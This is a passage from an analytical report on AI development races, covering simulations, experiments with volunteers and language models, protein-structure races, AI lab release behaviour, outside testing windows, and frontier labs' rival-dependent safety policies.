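Players in the simulation don't calculate any of this. Each of the 100 players is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. From time to time, a player compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other player earns relative to it, the more likely it is to switch to that player's strategy. Players also occasionally try a new strategy at random. The simulation measures how much time the population spends using each strategy.

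Han and colleagues find that, when the prize per round is much larger than b, players would earn more on average if everyone were safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe strategies tend to spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and between them players come to develop unsafely even though it leaves them worse off. Being conditionally safe doesn't help in a short race, because a player that starts safe falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

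The prize doesn't appear in either threshold, so once it is large enough to outweigh the earnings along the way, increasing it further doesn't change which strategy wins.

Adding teams raises the upper threshold because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. With five teams, the upper threshold is 94 percent. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent, so teams choose unsafe development against their collective interest over a wider range of risks.

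In very long races where a disaster is unlikely, players may instead be too cautious, taking precautions even though they would earn more on average without them. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races. That conclusion is based only on the players' own earnings, so it wouldn't apply to a disaster that also harmed the public.

The modelers chose all these numbers to explore the game and didn't measure them at AI companies. The copying rule also describes a large industry better than it describes a few labs that study each other closely. A real lab can anticipate a rival's next move, and it rarely has a hundred other labs to learn from.

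### Unequal connections and artificial players

In the basic simulation, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbors. The results hardly changed on a square grid where each player has four neighbors.

The results changed considerably on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections and most players have few. Unsafe play became much less common in short races. When safety was in the players' collective interest, the hubs tended to play safe, and the rest of the population followed them. Forcing the best-connected players to be safe reduced unsafe play further. In long races, making just the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to convert a population of 1,000 to safe play, even when the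 players would have earned more by taking risks.

This suggests that a regulator might get good results by concentrating on a few influential companies. But hubs are influential in the simulation partly because they take part in more races and so earn more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of connections, the results were nearly the same as on the grid. The players also differ in their number of connections rather than in their technology, so these simulations don't show what happens when one lab is ahead.

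Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play a version of the race with two to five companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The models could see which company was ahead, so this version does include a gap between companies.

The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected earnings. Relabeling the choices could change how the models played, even though the game was the same. The prize was always 100, so the experiment can't show how the effects of prize and gap combine. Varying the prize would be easy, but we would learn about the models and their prompts rather than the people who run AI labs.

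### RAND's model of a growing lead

All these simulations treat the prize as something a player collects at the end, but a lab can also spend its earnings on increasing its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this feedback between two economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology (T), hardware (H) and deployment (D), meaning how widely each economy uses AI.

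Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the economies are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. If the leader's technology is twice as good and its deployment is three times as extensive, its income per person is six times as high, provided hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, as in the regression example.

After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year according to

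change in T = λ_T × T + β × min(D, H)

change in D = λ_D × D + ρ × T − τ × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = λ_H × H + μ × Y,

where Y is the gap in income. The λ terms are usually negative and represent the follower catching up. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ is how much better technology increases its use. τ slows deployment when there isn't enough hardware, and μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware.

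If hardware is plentiful and both λ_T and λ_D are negative, the gaps close when

λ_T × λ_D > β × ρ.

The left side represents catching up and the right side represents the loop in which better technology leads to more use, and more use to better technology. When hardware is scarce, the leader has to buy more of it before it can use AI more widely. As long as the hardware gap would still tend to shrink on its own, the gaps then close when

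λ_T × (λ_H + μ) > β × μ.

One of Sytsma's examples sets all three λ terms to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would grow, because 0.0225 is less than 0.08. With scarce hardware, they would slowly close, because 0.015 is more than 0.01. Doubling μ to 0.1 would make the gaps grow again, because the leader would be buying hardware fast enough to escape the shortage.

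If λ_T is positive, better technology directly speeds up further progress, as in recursive self-improvement, and the gaps grow whatever the other numbers are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The gaps tended to close in 20 to 24 percent of them, whether the initial head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mostly made large gaps larger. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one.

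These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ_T, so they are not forecasts. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_T. But Sytsma drew λ_T evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five eighths of all runs had self-reinforcing technology by assumption. A narrower range would have produced far fewer extreme gaps.

The evidence behind the other ranges varies in quality. The rate at which deployment gaps close is based on the spread of smartphones, and the rate for hardware is based on how long chip factories and data centers take to build. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure to a wartime level of investment. β and ρ had no precedent, so Sytsma tried the full range from 0 to 1.

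The model would need different numbers for labs, because labs copy each other much faster than economies do. If rivals closed half of a technology gap every four months, λ_T would be about −2.1. The gaps in the example above would then close even with plentiful hardware, since 0.31 is more than 0.08. Labs also raise money from investors before they earn it, so low income might hold back a follower lab less than it would a follower country.

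Nobody in the model chooses how fast to go, so the model can't measure racing pressure directly. But it helps explain when a lead would last, and therefore when winning would be worth a lot. It also suggests why a follower might act while the gap is still small. In runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong measures to hold back the leader prevented a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if they began early, but only 12 percent of the time if they began once the leader was five times richer.

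### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. If arrows run from prize and gap to racing pressure, the table for pressure, whose probabilities are invented, has to cover every combination of prize and gap.

| Prize | Gap | Chance of high racing pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Wide | 10% |
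| Small | Narrow | 20% |
| Large | Wide | 30% |
| Large | Narrow | 80% |

The table shows the interaction, with a large prize adding 20 percentage points when the gap is wide and 60 when it is narrow. The interaction also holds on a proportional scale, since the large prize triples the chance when the gap is wide and quadruples it when the gap is narrow. But it is an assumption made by whoever filled in the table, rather than a result of the network. In practice the probabilities could come from data or from experts, and experts who already believed the central claim would reproduce it in their estimates.

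A network is more useful for tracking how causes are connected. Suppose the prize has a 60 percent chance of being large, and large prizes attract strong rivals, so the gap is narrow 70 percent of the time when the prize is large and 40 percent of the time when it is small. Pressure would then be high in 63 percent of races with a narrow gap and 19 percent of races with a wide one, a difference of about 45 points. Part of that difference arises because narrow gaps are more common when prizes are large. If something outside the race set the gap, the chance of high pressure would be 56 percent with a narrow gap and 22 percent with a wide one, a difference of 34 points.

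An influence diagram adds decisions and payoffs to the network. One decision could be whether a lab spends another month on testing. An arrow from the rival's progress to this decision would mean that the lab can see that progress before choosing, and removing the arrow would show what happens if the rival keeps it secret. The arrows can't form a loop, so if hurrying and the gap between the labs affect each other, the diagram needs a separate copy of each quantity for every month. This quickly increases the number of probabilities, and more of them have to be guessed.

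### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises simulate the interaction with people instead of equations. In *Intelligence Rising*, a board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game lasts four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter hadn't worked. The creators also built an online version but found the board game's results more instructive.

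Other exercises simulate how governments respond to a crisis rather than how labs compete. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play senior American officials who have to advise the president. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

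Exercises like these help find moves that a modeler might leave out. A team that falls behind could propose a merger, leak a rival's secrets or ask its government for help, none of which is possible in a contest model where labs choose only their speed. The players also have to act on incomplete information and decide whom to trust.

Games such as *Intelligence Rising* are much less suited to measuring how the size of the prize and the gap between teams interact. The designers set both, and the players' careers and savings don't depend on the result. A designer could still test the central claim by randomly assigning groups to a large or small prize and a wide or narrow gap. Ten games of *Intelligence Rising* for each of the four combinations would take 160 to 200 hours of play and produce only 40 independent results.

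## Evidence from experiments and other research races

Researchers have tested parts of racing theory on paid volunteers, scientists and companies. Their studies show how people respond to rivals and whether valuable research attracts competition and haste. None of the main studies varied both the size of the prize and the gap between competitors, so the evidence on how the two interact is indirect.

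### An AI race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on a game in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online, based on Han's earlier simulations. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Each race ended at random after at least five rounds. Players could see both companies' progress and previous choices.

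The company that got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies won 50 each. Choosing Unsafe also earned a company 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever its rival did. The winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

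The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. The table shows the average points a player earns from some simple strategies in a nine-round race, which is the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
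| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who always chose Safe would do much better than two who always chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a careful rival, and it added little risk. Each player was therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices in the race. They measured this willingness by asking each person to pick one of six gambles.

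The data supported neither hypothesis. The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time after the first round at both of these risk levels. One possible reason, judging from the table, is that the extra risk hardly reduced the temptation. Against a careful rival, a single Unsafe choice brought a player's earnings to 103 points at the lower level and 99 at the higher one.

The researchers added the 10 percent level later, and participants at that level chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the comparison is imperfect because these participants joined after the others and a much larger share of them came from South Africa.

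### How players reacted to their rivals

After the planned tests failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory results like these are less reliable than results from planned tests, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance.

They used a regression to predict 2,888 choices from the previous round's choices, the distance between the companies, and other factors. A positive coefficient means that a factor was associated with more Unsafe choices. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

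| Factor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Each step ahead, without adjusting for first-round choices | −0.238 | 0.113 |

The first coefficient applies to players who had just chosen Safe. If such a player would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after the rival chose Safe, that chance rises to about 65 percent after the rival chose Unsafe.

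The evidence on race position is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left first-round choices out of the regression. If the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

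The results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead. Pham and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data, report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders therefore include many habitual risk-takers, which could hide a tendency for people to become more careful once they are ahead. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than these results justify.

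There is better evidence that players respond to a rival's Unsafe choice, but the size of the response is uncertain. The coefficient fell to 0.28 and the p-value rose to 0.057 in the type of regression that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall.

The prize was 100 points in every race, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effect of the gap depends on the size of the prize. Zizzo had already used the same basic format in 2002, in a repeated patent-race experiment with uncertain progress.

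Domingos and Han review experiments that varied the prize in other kinds of contests. People often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, which fits the idea that a larger prize encourages recklessness. But they also take more risks when they are unlikely to win. A wide gap could therefore make the follower more reckless, although simple contest models predict that the follower will ease off.

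The AI race game captures a lab's temptation to match a less careful rival, but the stakes were tiny and each player had at most two minutes to decide. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A lab that ignored the danger to everyone else might be more reckless than these players, while a large company that answers to regulators and customers might be more careful.

### Language models in the same race

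Pham and colleagues compared the volunteers with seven language models playing the two-company race. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average, but the rival's previous choice, by far the best predictor of what people would do next, was a poor predictor of what the model would do. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the rival much as people did, but chose Unsafe less than half as often. Claude Opus 5 responded mostly to the risk level, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

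People also played in more varied ways than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people followed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

The models were very sensitive to how the prompt described the executive they were playing. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had almost no connection with how they played.

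In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because a model that often chooses Unsafe usually ends up in front, a difficulty that also arises in the human data.

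It is also unclear how well these seven models understood the game, because the researchers didn't give them the detailed test they gave Qwen2.5-7B. That small model, which isn't one of the seven, could recite the rules but lost track of the score.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Scientists race each other for much larger rewards than £2. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) is a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists upload their results to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

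The study is the closest available test of whether valuable research attracts competition and whether competition causes haste, because Hill and Stein could measure every step for thousands of similar projects:

- **Potential** is how often other scientists were likely to cite a structure in its first three years. Hill and Stein predicted this from facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.
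- **Competition** is whether a second team had already uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein when the first team's became public.
- **Speed** is the time between collecting X-ray data from a crystal of the protein and uploading the finished structure.
- **Quality** combines three technical measures, including how much detail the X-ray data show. The database calculates or checks them, so scientists can't exaggerate their own results.

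Hill and Stein compared high-potential structures (at the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (at the 10th) in a sample of 16,215 structures from university and company labs.

| | Low potential | Change for high potential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 6% | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Time to finish | About 1.8 years | 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality | – | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

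A standard deviation measures how much structures typically differ in quality, so a drop of 0.7 is considerable. The effect on speed is smaller, although the data leave out the time scientists spent growing the crystal, which is often the slowest part of the work.

In the economists' model, importance causes haste only because it attracts rivals. A scientist who works longer produces a better structure but is more likely to come second. Doubling a protein's importance doubles the value of both better quality and finishing first. These effects cancel out, so a scientist with no possible rival would spend just as long on an important protein as on an unimportant one. This supports the idea that a large prize matters more when there is competition, though the model concerns the presence of a rival rather than the size of the gap between rivals.

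### Were the important proteins just harder?

Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work with. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, and the estimated effect on quality fell by only about 10 percent. When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the drop in quality was still about half a standard deviation, but the effect on speed was no longer statistically significant.

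A stronger check uses scientists with less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups received public money to fill gaps in the database, and they published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs. If the difficulty of important proteins explained the results, both groups should have had similar problems with them. The table shows how high-potential structures differed from low-potential ones in each group.

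| | Other labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Scientists who needed to publish first hurried their important projects, while structural-genomics groups, which had less need to be first, took longer over theirs. The effect of a project's importance on its speed therefore depended on how much its scientists needed to be first. For AI labs, the equivalent distinction is between the size of the market and the size of the prize for being first.

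The comparison is imperfect because the structural-genomics groups mostly studied less popular proteins, and the quality of their work also fell for more important proteins. Either these groups cared somewhat about being first, or important proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein treat 0.39 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less to finish than others but were of almost the same quality, a result that fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein argue that their measure misses much of the competition scientists feared, because it counts only races in which both teams uploaded a structure.

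To get around this problem, they compared human proteins, which attract more competitors because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. Races were 3.3 percentage points more common for human proteins. They concluded that the extra competition shortened working time by two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

This method assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because they attract more competition. It also implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausibly large. Either the race measure captures only a small part of the competition, or human proteins differ in other ways too. The comparison with the structural-genomics groups is more convincing.

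### What scientists expect to do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that would appear in a top journal, and others one that would appear in a mid-ranking journal. The first group estimated a 72 percent chance that another team was working on something very similar, and the second group estimated 57 percent.

In another question, respondents were randomly told that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4 percent lower. Hurrying and cutting corners may therefore be less closely linked than they appear in the protein data, although scientists may also be reluctant to admit that they would cut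 corners.

Hill and Stein also found this pattern outside structural biology, in a wider survey that received 8,237 responses across fields from ecology to optics. In every field, scientists planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival, and in nearly every field they also planned fewer checks. The link between a project's importance and expected competition was strongest in structural biology, so scientists in other fields may be less hasty with their most important work.

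The survey varied importance and competition in separate questions, so it can't show whether a rival makes people rush important projects more than less important ones. To test this, the researchers could ask how long people would spend on projects for top and mid-ranking journals, each with and without a likely rival.

### What coming second costs

These scientists hurry even though the penalty for coming second is moderate. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to publish it in a top journal, according to an article quoted by iSchools, an association of university information schools. The article also describes a survey of 877 structural biologists, who considerably overestimated both the chance of being beaten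 and the harm it would do. A moderate prize can therefore cause a lot of haste if people overestimate it, and AI labs could make the same mistake.

Hill and Stein estimate that other scientists' later versions of the same structures eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap that they attribute to racing. But an improved version usually required a completely new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Depending on the assumptions, Hill and Stein put the total cost of these improvements since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

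An AI lab can similarly correct some faults by updating a model after release, but it can't undo a catastrophe that way. Evidence that science recovers from hasty work therefore has little bearing on the greatest dangers of an AI race.

Protein research resembles frontier AI in that teams keep their progress secret, better work takes longer, and the first to finish gains more than the second. But a new team can join a protein race for a fairly modest sum, while a new frontier lab needs billions of dollars. In Hill and Stein's model, teams rush more valuable projects because those projects attract more rivals. Value should therefore cause less haste in AI, unless existing labs respond to a growing market by competing more directly with each other.

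### Disk-drive and drug companies

Evidence from companies is more mixed. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied the hard-disk industry, which he considered especially suitable for detecting racing. Firms that trailed the technological leader innovated more than the leader did, even after Lerner adjusted for technological opportunities, limits on firms' access to money, and firms entering or leaving the industry.

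The result contradicts race models in which the leader works harder because it has more to protect. It is closer to the action-reaction pattern, in which firms take turns leading. But followers can improve their products by copying the leader, while the leader has to invent something new, so more innovation by followers doesn't prove that they tried harder.

Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers. These firms had a guaranteed customer, so they probably lost less by falling behind. If so, the effect of trailing depended on how much was at stake, which would be indirect evidence that the prize and the gap interact. Google resembles these firms because it uses its AI models in its own products and could keep doing so if a rival's models were somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on customers who can switch to a rival.

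The pattern was also weaker when there were many entrants, which suggests that firms respond most to their rivals when they have only a few. Frontier AI has few competitors, so in this respect it resembles the conditions in which Lerner found the strongest signs of racing.

Races seem more likely among drug companies, because a patent can protect the winner for years. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data on individual research programs at 10 large drug companies over more than 17 years. If companies were matching each other's efforts, their spending on the same kind of research should have risen and fallen together.

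Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between companies' spending, and it disappeared when they adjusted for the scientific opportunities open to all the companies. Changes in spending weren't correlated either. Each company's spending stayed similar from year to year, but spending differed considerably between companies. They suggest that the cost of changing course may be one reason. An AI lab that has signed computing contracts years in advance would also find it hard to change its spending in response to a rival's latest model, although it could still move chips and researchers between projects.

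A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research was going well. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as a sign that companies learned from each other's discoveries. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success should instead leave less for everyone else to find. AI labs learn from each other too, as the rapid copying of OpenAI's o1 showed, and a company that expects to benefit from a rival's breakthrough has less reason to fear it.

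The study doesn't rule out racing. Its authors acknowledge that theories of strategic competition allow for many patterns of spending. For example, one company's extra effort might encourage a close rival and discourage a distant one, leaving little correlation on average. The data also cover only the search for promising drugs, not the later clinical trials, where companies may compete differently. Adjusting for shared opportunities could hide some racing too, because it removes the average effect of a growing market. The same adjustment would remove that effect in a regression on AI labs.

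## How AI labs have behaved as leads shortened

If close rivals make labs hurry, a lab that is far ahead should take its time. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 fits this prediction. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 then held first place on Epoch AI's index for almost a year.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements partly because of the danger of a race. The company also asked forecasters how it could avoid speeding up the rest of the industry. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would both help. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months. It may have ignored part of the harm to others, or it may have thought the model's benefits were worth that harm.

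The long delay has other explanations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022, so it already had a very popular product before GPT-4 came out. The six months also included work other than safety testing. OpenAI elsewhere describes them as time spent on post-training, in which a lab teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This makes a product more useful as well as safer, so some of the delay would have made sense even in a close race. OpenAI also couldn't have known how long its lead would last, and Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4.

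### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google invented the transformer and built its own chatbots before ChatGPT appeared, but it mostly kept those chatbots from the public. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes the company as "caught flat-footed" despite what should have been a years-long head start.

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned faster ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google released its chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT. Bloomberg later reported that Google had launched Bard even though some employees thought it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

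Google's response to ChatGPT is probably the clearest case of a lab changing its safety reviews because of a rival's launch. However, it is a poor test of how the gap between labs alone affects their behavior, because ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business and showed that far more people wanted a chatbot than Google had assumed. Google therefore revised its estimates of both the market's value and its rival's position in the same few weeks. Google was also rushing to release technology it already had, which is easier than inventing something quickly.

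### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and overtook OpenAI for first place on Epoch AI's index. About two weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". According to The Wall Street Journal, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and regained first place 23 days after losing it.

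OpenAI could hardly have developed GPT-5.2 in the three weeks after Gemini's launch, although the release looks like a response to it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been working on the model for many months, and that the code red had helped but hadn't determined the release date. A rival's launch can bring forward the release of a nearly finished model by days or weeks, but it can't explain why the model was already nearly finished.

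Altman's order is still good evidence that OpenAI moved staff in response to a close rival. But the projects he reportedly postponed were commercial products, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety work to free up staff.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The Decoder noted that the company updated its safety policy shortly afterwards. The updated policy, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that OpenAI can now improve models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. OpenAI still plans occasional "deep dives" to check whether the automated tests work.

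The available figures show a more complicated pattern than a steady decline. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected what labs and testers have disclosed about pre-release access, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the entries. SecureBio, in the last row, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
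|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Several | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
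| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's windows for testing OpenAI's models grew longer between 2024 and the summer of 2025, although the Financial Times' report would suggest they grew shorter. Their length also doesn't follow the size of OpenAI's lead. METR had only six days with o1-preview, even though OpenAI's first reasoning models began a 200-day run in first place. It had three weeks with GPT-5, which it received in July 2025, the same month xAI's Grok 4 came within about two weeks of OpenAI's best model. If a close rival made OpenAI cut outside testing, METR should have had one of its shorter windows with GPT-5.

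Many of the testing windows were short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Anthropic said the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged on "fairly short notice".

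These figures cover only disclosed outside tests, but labs also test their own models. More frequent testing isn't always more thorough. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter cycle had left its teams less time to improve their methods.

The time between the end of training and release, which was seven months for GPT-4, would be a better comparison, but labs rarely publish the date when they finish training a model. The nearest substitute is the date when an outside tester first received a version of it. That was four weeks before release for GPT-5, 12 days for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lab may have finished training some time before then, or may still have been training the model, so the true delays could be longer or shorter. Still, a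 delay as long as GPT-4's now seems unlikely for most models, since OpenAI and Anthropic each release several in seven months.

### Shorter intervals between releases

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, measured the average number of days between a lab's major releases.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The average time between model releases from seven labs combined fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. Segreto warns that this figure exaggerates the change, because the combined interval shrinks whenever another lab starts releasing models, even if no lab speeds up.

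OpenAI and Anthropic released models more often, but faster progress could explain much of this. Epoch's index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models, and at that rate OpenAI's 103-day interval between releases corresponds to 1.7 points of progress. At the later rate of 14 points a year, its 52-day interval in 2025 corresponds to 2.0 points. A lab that released a new model after every 2 points of progress would therefore have roughly doubled its pace without any extra pressure. The 35-day interval in 2026 corresponds to only 1.3 points, which could mean that OpenAI had started to release smaller improvements. But if progress had by then sped up to 20 points a year, that interval would correspond to 1.9 points, about the same as before.

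Segreto points out that labs also stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them as they went along, a change that a lab can make only once.

The median stay in first place on Epoch's index is about seven weeks, close to OpenAI's 52-day interval between releases in 2025, partly because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. As a lab, OpenAI led the index for all but 39 days of 2025, yet it released models twice as often as in 2024. This fits poorly with the idea that losing first place makes a lab hurry. OpenAI may have been responding to rivals just behind it, or its own research may have sped up.

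Google's intervals between model releases became longer in 2026, when it was falling behind. This is consistent with the discouragement effect in contest models, but Google kept spending heavily on AI and didn't act as if it had given up. Siegler suggests internal politics, a lack of focus or a preference for other kinds of AI as possible explanations. Google may also have fallen behind because it had fewer good models to release, rather than slowing its releases because it was behind.

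### What safety policies allow when rivals don't hold back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies for dealing with severe risks, and each policy now makes some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's clause applies if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm this, it says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

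Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment that depends on the company's lead over competitors. It covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

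Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats other companies' models as one factor in deciding whether a release is acceptable. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | A rival's weak safeguards | Loss of a significant lead | Weak safeguards on similar public models |
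| What the lab may do | Lower its own safeguards | End a promised delay | Treat its own release as adding little risk |
| Main limit | Must stay safer than the rival | Must match rivals if all of them have strong safeguards | Must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |
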